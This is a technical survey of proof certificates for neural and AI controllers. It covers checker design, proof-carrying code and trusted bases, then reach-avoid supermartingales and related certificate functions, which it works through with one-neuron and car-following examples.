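# Proof certificates for AI controllers: formats, what they can express, and the size of the trusted checker

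## What a proof certificate is and what has to be trusted

A proof certificate is data that accompanies a claim and lets a simple program, the checker, confirm the claim without repeating the search that established it. People first used certificates for claims about mathematics and ordinary software. Researchers now also want them for controllers, which are programs that read measurements from a physical system, such as a car or an aircraft, and choose its next action. The need is greatest for learned controllers, which are usually neural networks. Their behaviour comes from training on data, so engineers have no written rules that would show them why the controller is safe.

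### Why testing does not settle the question

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives a small example of such a controller. One car follows another, which drives at constant speed. Let $p$ be the gap between them and $v$ the rate at which the gap changes, so $v$ is negative while the rear car is catching up. A neural network $f$ takes $p$ and $v$ and sets a relative acceleration $a$, and the cars then move according to $p' = v$ and $v' = -a$. The network replaces a classical controller that sets $a = -B$, where $B$ is a fixed braking constant. The safety claim is that if $p > v^2/2B$ when the network acts, then $p > 0$ from then on, so the cars never touch.

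That claim covers every pair $(p, v)$ in a region that contains infinitely many of them. A tester who simulates a million pairs can refute the claim by finding one crash, but a million safe runs don't prove it, because a neural network may still fail at pairs between the tested ones. Komendantskaya recalls the discovery that even very accurate image classifiers can change their answer when someone alters the pixels imperceptibly.

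McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, list two common objections to testing: it can prove the presence of errors but never their absence, and it works only on inputs whose correct output is already known. The second matters little for a car, since anyone can recognise a collision in a simulation, but the first applies fully. A large random sample can be used to estimate how often the controller fails, provided that the states it meets in service come from the same distribution as the sample. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at the British research agency ARIA, similarly objects that when a large AI model passes its tests, this gives very little confidence about prompts outside the test set. He asks for a bound on the probability of failure that holds for every member of an infinite family of starting conditions, which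 only a proof can supply.

### Finding an answer and checking it

The general theory of certificates comes from algorithm design. A certifying algorithm takes an input $x$ and returns an output $y$ together with a witness $w$, and a separate checker accepts or rejects the triple. McConnell and colleagues describe the task by a precondition $\varphi(x)$, which the input should satisfy, and a postcondition $\psi(x,y)$, which makes $y$ a correct answer. The checker evaluates a predicate $W(x,y,w)$ for which

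$$\varphi(x) \wedge W(x,y,w) \Rightarrow \psi(x,y).$$

They also require that $W$ be trivial to evaluate and that the implication have a simple proof, and they deliberately leave both requirements informal. In their view, the user must be able to see *why* the witness proves the answer, so a short checker alone is not enough.

Finding values that make a formula over yes/no variables true can be much harder than checking them. With fifty variables there are about $10^{15}$ combinations, and every known search method takes exponential time in some cases. Checking a proposed combination takes one pass through the formula. For example, a = true, b = false, c = true makes all three brackets true in (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c), whether the values came from a lucky guess or a buggy solver. Dalrymple is interested in certificates because of this asymmetry. He wants to hand the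 search for proofs to powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands, and still have confidence in the proofs.

The opposite answer, that *no* combination works, is harder to certify because there is nothing to substitute. Sometimes a short witness still exists. For example, a graph is bipartite if two colours are enough to give the ends of every edge different colours. Such a colouring certifies a yes, and a closed loop with an odd number of edges certifies a no, because colours would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible when the number of edges is odd. The user can check this without knowing the theorem that every non-bipartite graph contains such a loop. For formulas in general, nobody has found a witness that is always this short, and the evidence for a no is typically a proof, which can be very long. Most safety claims are negative in this way, such as the claim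 that no starting state leads to a crash.

McConnell and colleagues trace their interest in certificates to a bug in LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. In 1991 LEDA gained a test for whether a graph can be drawn in the plane without crossing edges. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher, who ran the library, a graph that the program had declared undrawable, along with a drawing of it. They needed some days to find the fault, which was in the code and not in the published algorithm. Because of this, they made later versions of the program return evidence for either answer. A certificate of this sort shows that one output is correct, but not that the program is correct on other inputs. If the checker rejects the certificate, the user cannot tell whether the answer was wrong or only the certificate.

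### Certificate functions and derivations

For controllers, the evidence takes two quite different forms. The first is a certificate function: a function on the system's states whose stated inequalities, if they hold everywhere required, imply the property claimed. Komendantskaya's precondition suggests one for the car,

$$h(p,v) = p - \frac{v^2}{2B}.$$

Suppose the network satisfies $f(p,v) \le -B$ wherever $h > 0$, and the car holds the acceleration that the network outputs. Then $v' = -a \ge B$. The rate of change of $h$ is $v(1 - v'/B)$. While the gap is closing, $v$ is negative and the factor in brackets is zero or negative, so $h$ cannot fall. Since $h$ starts positive, it stays positive, and so does the gap, because $p \ge h$. Once $v$ reaches zero, it keeps rising, so the gap stops shrinking.

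The argument covers infinitely many starting states in a few lines, without simulating a trajectory. But writing down $h$ is only part of the proof. Each inequality is a proof obligation, a statement that must be shown true for the whole claim to follow. The inequality $p \ge h$ is immediate because $v^2/2B$ cannot be negative. Showing that $h$ does not fall takes some calculus. The last obligation, $f(p,v) \le -B$ at every state with $h > 0$, depends on the weights of a particular network and is impractical to check by hand for a network of any significant size.

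The second form of evidence, a derivation, can discharge such obligations. It is a proof written as a sequence or tree of rule applications in a fixed logic. A typical rule allows the step from "A and B" to "A". A checker compares each step with the rule cited for it and rejects the derivation if any step doesn't match, so it needs no information about cars or networks.

Dalrymple lists both forms of certificate among those that could help prove bounds on a system's behaviour. Barrier certificates and reach-avoid supermartingales are functions on states, while LFSC and Alethe are formats for derivations. His programme plans a single language to unify as many kinds as possible. Even the car example requires some combination of this sort. Komendantskaya splits the claim about the car into three lemmas. The first is that the network satisfies some property of its own inputs and outputs. The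 second is that any network with that property satisfies a property stated in physical terms, once it is wrapped in the conversion between physical units and the scaled numbers it was trained on. The third is that any controller with the physical property keeps the whole system safe. Tools that are good at the first lemma tend to be useless for the third, which involves differential equations.

### Networks, solvers and proof assistants

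Most of this work deals with ReLU networks. Each neuron forms a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs plus a constant and outputs $\max(0, z)$, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function. A neuron is thus linear in each of two regimes, active (it outputs $z$) and inactive (it outputs zero). If the regime of every neuron is fixed, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse, but $n$ neurons allow up to $2^n$ combinations of regimes.

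*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines the task of a network verifier as finding an input $x$ to the network $f$ such that $P(x)$ holds and $Q(f(x))$ fails, or concluding that there is none, where $P$ is a given condition on inputs and $Q$ a given condition on outputs. The paper's oldest benchmark is ACAS Xu, a network that reads five measurements of an approaching aircraft and picks one of five advisories. One required property is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when that aircraft is straight ahead and closing.

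Some verifiers are closely related to SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which decide whether a logical formula about numbers and other data can be satisfied. To prove that a claim holds for all inputs, the engineer submits its negation. The answer UNSAT means that no assignment satisfies the negation, so the claim holds. For example, consider a single neuron $y = \max(0, 2x - 1.6)$ and the claim that $y \le 0.5$ whenever $0 \le x \le 1$. The negation is that some $x$ in that range gives $y > 0.5$. If the neuron is active, $2x - 1.6 > 0.5$ requires $x > 1.05$, which is outside the range. If it is inactive, $y$ is zero. Neither case satisfies the negation, so the answer is UNSAT. In VNN-LIB, the standard query language for network verifiers, the user has to write the negation by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, and a mistake there produces a valid proof of the wrong claim.

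Anyone can check a solver's counterexample by running the network on it, but an UNSAT answer without a proof has to be taken on trust from a large program. Komendantskaya reports that even complete network verifiers, which in theory always reach the right answer, suffer from implementation bugs and numerical imprecision that can make them unsound, and that an attacker could exploit this. She considers it nearly infeasible to prove a mature verifier correct, because it is a complex library spread over several platforms. Developers of SMT solvers faced the same problem earlier and had their solvers write out a proof for a simpler program to check.

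Proof assistants, such as Agda, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq), are general systems for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Their logics can express nearly anything a mathematician would state. In many of them, the user writes a script that calls tactics, which are small programs that search for the detailed steps of a proof. A comparatively small part of the system, the kernel, then checks whether those steps obey the logic. If the kernel is sound, a faulty tactic cannot produce a false theorem.

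### The de Bruijn criterion

In 1968, Nicolaas de Bruijn conceived Automath, an early proof checker that Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022) describe in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, define the de Bruijn criterion, which a system satisfies if a small, independent program can check its proofs. The program can be small because a logic has few rules. Even when a proof runs to megabytes, the program that checks it can be short enough for a logician to read. Checking is also easier than proving, because an algorithm can always decide whether a given text is a proof of a statement, while no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, adds that without a simple final tool, the need for verification would never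 end, because each verifier would need another to verify it.

Some respected proof assistants do not store their proofs. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, describes one such design, the LCF architecture, which Robin Milner devised after proofs had filled the memory of his first system. In this design a theorem is a value of a protected data type, and only the axioms and inference rules can create such values. The program performs each proof step and then discards it. This protects the logic well, but a sceptic has to trust the program that ran, because there is no proof file to check elsewhere. Paulson defends the design and is irritated by the "moral superiority" of those who insist on stored proofs. His defence is reasonable for a mathematician working alone, but it is harder to apply to a controller that passes from a supplier to a regulator, since the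 regulator needs something to check without rerunning the supplier's software.

The criterion also creates a tension between keeping the checker small and keeping proofs short. Some proofs contain long computations, and writing each arithmetical step as a logical inference makes them enormous. Barendregt and Wiedijk describe systems that let the checker run certain computations itself, which shortens the proofs but makes the checker larger. They think this tradeoff is justifiable because the basic steps of a computation are simple.

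### Proof-carrying code

Attaching proofs to artefacts began as a way to run programs from untrusted sources. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed that an operating system could accept such a program's binary if it came with a formal proof of its safety. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) worked out the scheme in more detail. The recipient, or code consumer, publishes a safety policy. The producer compiles the program, annotates its loops with invariants (conditions that hold on every pass) and proves a logical formula called the verification condition, whose truth implies that the code obeys the policy. The consumer then recomputes the verification condition from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves it.

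That second computation ties the proof to the artefact. Changing the code usually changes the formula, and the old proof then fails to prove the new formula. If somebody changes the code and proof so that they still match, the new code is also safe, so the scheme needs no cryptography or trust in the producer. The producer does the hard work of constructing the proof once, and the consumer can run the program many times without further checks.

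Necula's main example was a hand-optimised assembly routine that adds up a list of integers, and his policy concerned types and permitted memory addresses. The designer of the language or the machine sets the rules for those. A policy for a braking car has to mention gaps and speeds, so somebody must also decide which equations describe how they change.

### Trusted core and trusted base

The trusted core is the part of a proof system's code where an error could make the system accept a false claim. In a proof assistant, this is the kernel. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the conclusion to hold for the real system, including the core, the axioms, the translation of the problem into logic, the compiler, the hardware and the model of the world. Published size figures usually cover something close to the core. For example, *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* reports under 2,700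 lines for the logic, safety predicate and checker of a proof-carrying-code system.

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, treats whether a file is a derivation in the stated logic as a formal question that a machine can answer. Compilers, operating systems and processors do have bugs, but one can recompile the checker with a different compiler and run it on a different machine, and Pollack finds it incredible that independent platforms would make the same mistake. Changing platforms does not protect against a bug in the checker's own code, because the same code runs on all of them.

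His other question is *which* theorem the derivation proves. No machine can settle this, because it requires comparing a formal statement with an informal intention. A person has to read the final statement, its assumptions and all the definitions it depends on, but not the proof. Even this reading relies on software, because the checker works on an internal data structure while the reader sees printed text, and a faulty printing routine can display a different theorem from the one the checker accepted. Paulson regards wrong definitions as the most important remaining concern. He considers them far more serious for real-world problems than for pure mathematics, where the definitions usually already exist.

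A check can succeed even though the claim is false if it relies on a precondition that does not hold. In the binary search example, McConnell and colleagues certify that a number $z$ is missing from a sorted list by giving two neighbouring entries, one below $z$ and one above. If the list is not sorted, the check still succeeds, but $z$ may be elsewhere in the list. The model of the world is the same kind of precondition. The proof about the car assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed. If that car brakes hard, the two may collide even though every step of the proof is valid.

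The network can differ from its model as well. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verification often treats a network's numbers as exact reals, while the implementation uses limited-precision floating-point numbers. A network that only just meets $f(p,v) \le -B$ in real arithmetic may violate it on the car's processor because of rounding error. No checker will detect this if the formula it checks describes only the real-number version.

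## Reach-avoid supermartingales: a function that bounds the chance of failure

The function $h$ in the car example works because nothing in that system is random. Most physical systems also face disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors, so even a good controller may occasionally fail. Engineers then want a bound on the probability of failure. They usually also want proof that the controller completes its task, since it could keep the car safe by never moving it. A reach-avoid claim covers both. It means that, with probability at least $p$, the system reaches a target set of states without entering an unsafe set on the way.

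Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate function for such claims, the reach-avoid supermartingale or RASM. They consider systems that move in discrete steps,

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t), \omega_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state, the policy $\pi$ is the controller, and $\omega_t$ is a random disturbance with a known distribution. The states form a closed and bounded set. The function $f$ is Lipschitz continuous, so its output changes at most in proportion to a change in its inputs. The claim has no time limit. According to Žikelić and colleagues, earlier reach-avoid methods worked only for a fixed number of steps, for polynomial dynamics or for systems without randomness.

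### The four conditions

Let $X_0$ be the set of initial states, $X_T$ the target set and $X_U$ the unsafe set, and let $p$ be at least 0 and less than 1. A RASM is a continuous function $V$ from states to real numbers that meets four conditions:

1. Nonnegativity: $V(x) \ge 0$ at every state.
2. Initial condition: $V(x) \le 1$ at every state in $X_0$.
3. Safety: $V(x) \ge \frac{1}{1-p}$ at every state in $X_U$.
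4. Expected decrease: there is a number $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, at every state $x$ outside $X_T$ where $V(x) \le \frac{1}{1-p}$,

$$V(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[V(f(x,\pi(x),\omega))\big] + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\omega$ is the average over the random disturbance, and the same $\varepsilon$ must work at all of these states. $V$ can be read as a danger score. A trajectory that starts with a score of 1 or less must reach $1/(1-p)$ before it can be unsafe, even though the score tends to fall. For $p = 0.9$ the score has to grow at least tenfold, and for $p = 0.99$ at least a hundredfold. The fourth condition does not apply to states inside the target or states whose score is already above $1/(1-p)$.

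The definition excludes $p = 1$ because the threshold would then be infinite. A RASM therefore can't prove that success is certain when there is an unsafe set to avoid. If there is no unsafe set, one can drop the safety condition and require the expected decrease at every state outside the target. The function is then a ranking supermartingale, which proves that the system reaches the target with probability 1. Researchers first used this older tool to prove that randomised programs terminate.

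### A controller with one neuron

Consider a system whose state is a single number $x$ between 0 and 10. The controller is one ReLU neuron with an output weight of $-\frac12$, and a random shock $w$ disturbs the system at every step:

$$u = -\tfrac12\max(0,x), \qquad x' = x + u + w.$$

The shock $w$ is 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Since $x$ is never negative, the controller halves it, and the next state is $x/2 + w$. The system starts somewhere in $[3,4]$, the target is $[0,2]$ and the unsafe set is $[8,10]$.

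The function $V(x) = x/4$ is a RASM for $p = \frac12$, which puts the threshold at 2. It is never negative on $[0,10]$. On the initial states it is at most $4/4 = 1$, and on the unsafe states it is at least $8/4 = 2$. For the expected decrease, the average shock is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x')] = \frac{x/2 + 0.5}{4} = \frac{x+1}{8}, \qquad V(x) - \mathbb{E}[V(x')] = \frac{x-1}{8}.$$

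Outside the target, $x$ is greater than 2, so the difference is greater than $\frac18$, and $\varepsilon = \frac18$ works. The certificate therefore guarantees success with probability at least one half.

The system is simple enough to work out the true probability as well. From any state in $[3,4]$, a step without a shock lands in $[1.5,2]$, inside the target. A step with a shock lands in $[6.5,7]$, which is neither target nor unsafe. From there, another shock leads to $[8.25,8.5]$ and failure, while a step without one leads back to $[3.25,3.5]$, inside the initial set. The probability of failure $q$ is thus the same for every initial state and satisfies

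$$q = 0.1\,(0.1 + 0.9\,q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{0.01}{0.91} \approx 0.011.$$

The controller succeeds about 98.9% of the time. The certified 50% is correct but very loose.

### Why the conditions imply the bound

A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its current value. A gambler's fortune in a casino that favours the house is an example. Žikelić and colleagues prove their theorem by turning $V$ into such a process.

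Let $\lambda = 1/(1-p)$, and let $M_t$ be the process that equals $V(x_t)$ along a random trajectory from a fixed initial state $x_0$ until one of two events freezes it. If $V$ reaches $\lambda$ or more, $M_t$ stays at $\lambda$ from then on. If the state enters the target while $V$ has always been below $\lambda$, $M_t$ stays at 0 from then on.

The average of $M_t$ never rises. Before the process freezes, the state is outside the target and $V$ is below $\lambda$, so the fourth condition applies and $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ on average in the next step. Freezing never raises the value, since it replaces a value of at least 0 with 0, or a value of at least $\lambda$ with $\lambda$. Once frozen, the process doesn't change.

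The process also freezes with probability 1. Let $T$ be the number of steps until this happens. Each step lowers the average by at least $\varepsilon$ on those trajectories that are still moving:

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{t+1}] \le \mathbb{E}[M_t] - \varepsilon\,\mathbb{P}(T > t).$$

The average starts at $V(x_0)$ and cannot fall below zero, so these reductions total at most $V(x_0)$. Summing $\mathbb{P}(T>t)$ over all $t$ gives the average of $T$, so $\mathbb{E}[T] \le V(x_0)/\varepsilon$. This bound is finite, so the trajectory freezes with probability 1. The argument needs $\varepsilon$ to be strictly positive, because a system that never moves would meet the condition with $\varepsilon = 0$ without ever reaching the target.

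In their appendix, Žikelić and colleagues give this bound as $V(x_0)$, without dividing by $\varepsilon$, which can't be right in general. In the one-neuron example, $V$ is 1 at the initial state $x = 4$, but the process takes $1.1/0.91 \approx 1.21$ steps on average to freeze. The error is harmless because the theorem only needs the average to be finite. But the theorem is part of the trusted base of every certificate that relies on it, so the error shows why people want a proof assistant to check even published theorems of this kind.

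It remains to bound the probability of freezing at $\lambda$. Let $q_n$ be the probability that this has happened by step $n$. These trajectories contribute $\lambda q_n$ to the average of $M_n$, and all others contribute zero or more. The average is still at most $V(x_0)$, which is at most 1 by the initial condition. Hence

$$\lambda\, q_n \le V(x_0) \le 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_n \le \frac{1}{\lambda} = 1 - p.$$

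This holds for every $n$, so the probability of ever freezing at $\lambda$ is at most $1-p$. Except on a set of trajectories with probability zero, the process otherwise freezes at 0, so it freezes at 0 with probability at least $p$. On those trajectories, $V$ stays below $\lambda$ until the state reaches the target. Because $V$ is at least $\lambda$ on every unsafe state, the system reaches the target without first being unsafe, which proves the theorem.

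The same inequality gives a better bound for initial states with a lower score. In the example, $V(3) = \frac34$, so the probability of failure starting from $x = 3$ is at most $\frac38$ instead of $\frac12$.

### Why the certified probability can be so low

The argument uses only averages. For $p = \frac12$, a system might start with a score of 1 and jump straight either to the target, where the score is 0, or to an unsafe state, where the score is 2. If the unsafe jump is only slightly less likely than the jump to the target, the bound is nearly exact. In the one-neuron example, the score falls much faster than the conditions require, and the proof does not use the extra decrease.

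A better function closes part of the gap. Take

$$V_2(x) = \frac{\max(0,\,x - 1.5)}{2.5}.$$

$V_2$ is also a single ReLU neuron. It is at most 1 on the initial states and 2.6 at $x=8$. The expected decrease is smallest just above $x = 2$, where $V_2$ is 0.2 and its average after one step is 0.18, so $\varepsilon = 0.02$ works. This certifies a success probability of $1 - 1/2.6$, or about 61.5%, for the same controller. The certified probability therefore depends on the certificate as well as the controller, and a low figure may only mean that nobody has found a good $V$.

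The claim also covers only the time until the system reaches the target. The controller keeps running after that, and the shocks continue. From any state $x$, three shocks in a row lead to $x/8 + 8.75$, which is unsafe. Three consecutive shocks eventually happen with probability 1, after about 1,110 steps on average. So a controller that succeeds 98.9% of the time in the reach-avoid sense is certain to enter the unsafe set eventually if it keeps running. The reach-avoid claim is appropriate for a task that ends on arrival, such as docking. For a controller that has to hold a position, it omits most of the behavior that matters, which comes after arrival.

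### Learning the policy and the certificate together

For realistic systems, writing down $V$ by hand is hard. When the dynamics are polynomial, engineers can use sum-of-squares programming, which searches for polynomials that are sums of squares and therefore non-negative. This method does not apply directly to neural networks, and Žikelić and colleagues note that it scales poorly with the number of state variables. They represent both the policy and $V$ as neural networks and use a loop in which a learner trains the networks and a verifier checks the result.

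The learner initializes the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. It keeps three lists of sample states, one each for the initial, safety and expected decrease conditions, and trains the networks to reduce the violations on these lists. For example, an unsafe state adds to the loss if $V$ is below $1/(1-p)$ there. The learner estimates the expected value of $V$ after a step by averaging over sampled disturbances. $V$ is nonnegative without any training, because its last layer applies a function whose output is always positive. A further term in the loss penalizes steep networks, which take more computation to verify.

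The verifier then checks the remaining three conditions over the entire state space, using a grid and bounds on how much the functions can vary between grid points. If a condition fails, the verifier returns the states where it failed. The learner adds them to its lists and retrains both networks, and the verifier uses a finer grid in the next round. The loop ends when a candidate passes, or returns "unknown" if time runs out first.

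Suppose the user asks for $p = 0.6$ in the one-neuron example, so the threshold is 2.5. If the learner proposes $V(x) = x/4$, the verifier returns 8 as a counterexample because $V(8) = 2$ is too low. Training on this state raises $V$ at the edge of the unsafe set, and the learner might then produce $V_2$, which passes because $V_2(8) = 2.6$.

This arrangement keeps the learner out of the trusted core. The learner estimates averages from samples, and a bad estimate can at worst waste a round, since $V$ still has to pass the verifier. But an error in the verifier can make it accept a false claim. The verifier checks a stricter version of the expected decrease at the grid points, so it may reject a valid $V$ and may return states that are not real violations. The answer "unknown" therefore does not imply that the policy is unsafe.

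### The first results

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with a two-dimensional state: a linear system with limits on the control signal, an inverted pendulum with added noise, and a task in which an agent must reach the centre of a square without hitting either of two obstacles. Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons, and each run had a limit of three hours. In the first experiment, they trained the initial policy for 100 iterations and then looked for the highest probability they could certify.

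The baseline for comparison used the earlier ranking supermartingales, which only prove that the system reaches the target, and derived a safety bound afterwards from their values on the unsafe set. A second experiment cut the initial training to 20 iterations to test whether the loop could repair a poor policy. One run kept the policy fixed and trained only $V$, and the other allowed both networks to be trained.

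| Task | Ranking supermartingale, safety read off afterwards | RASM | Poor policy, only $V$ trained | Poor policy, both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% | fail | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | fail | fail |
| Collision avoidance | fail | 90.4% | fail | 80.9% |

The comparison supports training for both parts of the claim at once. Requiring a function only to fall on average does not make it high on the unsafe set, and this makes the result on the pendulum 44 percentage points worse. The repair results show how much it helps to be able to change the policy. The loop found no certificate for any of the three tasks with the policy fixed, but it found certificates for two of them when both networks were trainable, and it needed only four rounds on the linear system.

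The percentages are lower bounds on the probability of success, and they vary with the training run. On the linear system, the repaired policy has a higher certified probability than the one that began with five times as much training. The tasks are also easier than their names suggest. In the linear system, every initial state is within 0.05 of the target, and the unsafe set is at least 1.15 away. The pendulum's initial set contains the whole target set, so some runs start in the target. An upper bound of 7% or 8% on the probability of failure in such tasks is far too weak for an aircraft, although the true probability may be much lower.

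Žikelić and colleagues also improve the bound after training. They subtract the smallest value of $V$ from $V$, rescale the result so that its maximum on the initial set is 1, and compute a new $p$ from its minimum on the unsafe set. These steps do not affect whether $V$ falls on average. But the new threshold may correspond to a higher level of the original function, so the rescaled certificate is valid only if the expected decrease also holds at the additional states below that level.

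### Higher probabilities, time limits and changed systems

When $p$ is close to 1, $V$ has to rise very steeply between the initial and unsafe sets. For $p = 0.999999$, the threshold is one million, so $V$ has to rise from 1 to a million. Checking a network this steep requires a very fine grid. Badings and colleagues (2024) therefore use logarithmic certificates, in which the network represents the natural logarithm of $V$ and only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. The expected decrease still has to hold for $V$ itself, because averaging the logarithm of $V$ gives a different result from averaging $V$ and then taking the logarithm.

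Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, let the certificate depend on the number of steps remaining. They start from the exact probability $W_k(x)$ of succeeding within $k$ steps from the state $x$. It is 1 in the target and 0 in the unsafe set. Elsewhere $W_0$ is 0, and for $k \ge 1$

$$W_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[W_{k-1}(x')\big].$$

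In the one-neuron example, this recursion gives 90% for one step and $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 98.1\%$ for three steps, already close to the true 98.9%. For most systems nobody can compute $W_k$ exactly, so Mazouz and colleagues look for a function $R(x,k)$ that stays below it, up to some slack. The slack is necessary because $W_0$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the target, which a continuous function cannot do. If $R$ is at least $\gamma$ on all initial states with $H$ steps remaining, then the probability of success within $H$ steps is at least

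$$\gamma - \Big(\alpha_H + \sum_{i=1}^{H}\beta_i\Big),$$

where the $\alpha_i$ are the slack allowed on the target and unsafe sets, and the $\beta_i$ are the slack allowed in each step of the recursion.

Unlike a RASM, which is high where danger is near, this certificate is high where success is likely. Mazouz and colleagues state that their formulation includes the earlier supermartingale certificate for unlimited time as a special case. They argue that a function that can't change with time needs a larger network to serve the same purpose. Their method avoids neural network verification by using polynomials and sum-of-squares programming. However, it assumes polynomial dynamics, so a neural controller would first need a polynomial approximation with a proven error bound.

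VeRecycle, a method from 2025, can reuse a certificate after the system changes, provided the dynamics have changed only in a known part of the state space. The one-neuron example shows why this is possible. Suppose a fault makes the controller unreliable whenever $x$ is between 7 and 8. The old dynamics still apply until the state first reaches 7, where $V = x/4$ is $\frac74$. By the inequality in the proof, the probability of ever reaching 7 is at most $1/\frac74 = \frac47$. So even if the faulty controller always fails from that point on, the system succeeds with probability at least $\frac37$, or about 43%, compared with the original bound of 50%. Nobody has to train or verify a new function to get this bound.

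### Continuous time

A discrete-time certificate covers only the moments at which the model takes a step. A real car moves between those moments as well. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, adapt the method to stochastic differential equations, which describe a state that drifts and receives random pushes at every instant. For a one-dimensional state with drift $f$ and noise of size $g$, the average rate of change of $V$ is

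$$\mathcal{G}V(x) = f(x)\,V'(x) + \tfrac12\, g(x)^2\, V''(x).$$

The second term comes from the noise. If $V$ curves upwards, random pushes raise its average even when they leave the average state unchanged. A certificate for a system without noise would leave out this term.

The conditions otherwise resemble those of a RASM. If $V$ is at most $\alpha$ on the initial states and at least $\beta$ on the unsafe states, and $\mathcal{G}V$ is below a negative constant at the relevant states in between, then the system reaches the target safely with probability at least $1 - \alpha/\beta$. When $\alpha = 1$, this is $1 - 1/\beta$, which is the RASM bound with $\beta$ in place of $1/(1-p)$. $V$ must be twice differentiable, so its network has to use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU.

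Neustroev and colleagues certified a neural controller for an inverted pendulum and a simple linear controller for a two-dimensional random process common in finance. They kept both controllers fixed and trained only $V$. Training needed between 3 and 11 runs of the verifier, and each run took 15 to 21 seconds on average.

They also add conditions for remaining in the target, which a RASM leaves out. However, their model assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium, the state where the controller tries to hold the system. Their pendulum does not meet this assumption, because its noise has the same size everywhere. This matters for the claim about staying in the target, because persistent noise will eventually push the pendulum out, much as the shocks do in the one-neuron example.

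The reach-avoid bound does not depend on that assumption. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) use the bound without the conditions for staying, and combine the learner and verifier in one program. The program divides the state space into cells, computes for each cell how badly $V$ could violate a condition anywhere inside it, and trains the network to reduce the total. When the total reaches zero, $V$ is a valid certificate and needs no further check.

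For a success probability of 95% on two-dimensional systems, this takes far fewer cells than the method of Neustroev and colleagues. On the pendulum it needed about 9,200 cells instead of 49,300, although the run took longer (423 seconds against 129). On a three-dimensional system the older method ran out of memory, while Kong and colleagues succeeded with systems of up to five dimensions. Their certificate took 11 minutes in three dimensions, 71 minutes in four and almost 32 hours in five. They also trained controllers together with certificates for four systems of two or three dimensions. One was a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft changing from hover to forward flight, and that run took about 23 hours.

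For larger systems, Kong and colleagues offer a statistical method that handles ten dimensions in about a minute and a half. They sample a million states and adjust the last layer of $V$ until all conditions hold at every sample. With a confidence of $1 - 10^{-9}$, the conditions then hold everywhere except in a region that contains at most 0.013% of the sampling distribution. The bound $1 - 1/\beta$ applies only if they also hold in that region, whose location is unknown. Even a tiny region can invalidate the bound if many trajectories pass through it, so this faster method does not provide a proof.

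### Lyapunov functions, barriers and contraction metrics

RASMs belong to a larger family of certificate functions, and the members prove quite different things. The one-neuron example separates them well.

| Certificate | Main requirement | What it proves | In the one-neuron example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | falls at every step outside the target | every trajectory approaches the target | does not exist |
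| Barrier certificate | separates all reachable states from the unsafe set | no trajectory is ever unsafe | does not exist |
| Stochastic barrier | does not rise on average | a bound on the probability of ever being unsafe | only the trivial bound |
| Ranking supermartingale | falls by $\varepsilon$ on average outside the target | the system reaches the target with probability 1 | $x/4$ |
| RASM | the four conditions above | the system reaches the target safely with probability at least $p$ | $x/4$, with $p = \frac12$ |
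| Contraction metric | the distance between any two trajectories shrinks | trajectories forget where they started | ordinary distance, which halves at each step |

Lyapunov functions are the oldest of these and the standard proof of stability for systems without randomness. A Lyapunov function decreases along every trajectory, so if its value starts below some level, it stays below that level. This also proves safety if the function's value is above that level at every unsafe state. No such function exists in the one-neuron example, because an unbroken run of shocks is possible and drives the state towards 10. Neustroev and colleagues object to worst-case reasoning because it can reject a controller based on trajectories that have probability zero.

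The function $h$ from the car example is a barrier certificate. It proves that the cars never touch, and it would prove the same for a car that stops and never moves again. In the one-neuron system, two shocks in a row lead from 3 to 8.25, so no barrier certificate can exist there. A stochastic barrier function only requires that its average value doesn't rise, and Žikelić and colleagues point out that this is the same as a RASM with an empty target and $\varepsilon = 0$. A stochastic barrier function still can't give a useful bound here, because the system is certain to become unsafe eventually. The RASM can certify 50% only because its guarantee ends when the system reaches the target.

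The function $x/4$ works unchanged as the ranking supermartingale, since $(x-1)/8$ is greater than $\frac18$ at every state above 2, including the unsafe ones. It proves that the system reaches the target with probability 1, but the system may enter the unsafe set first.

Contraction metrics compare two trajectories of the same system instead of comparing one trajectory with a fixed set. If two copies of the one-neuron system start at different points and receive the same shocks, the distance between them halves at every step. Engineers use this property to show that a controller can follow a planned path, because any deviation from the path dies out. To prove safety, they also need a bound on the disturbances and a planned path that stays far enough from the unsafe set. The metric alone does not prove safety, because two copies of the one-neuron system soon follow nearly the same trajectory,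 and three shocks in a row take both into the unsafe set.

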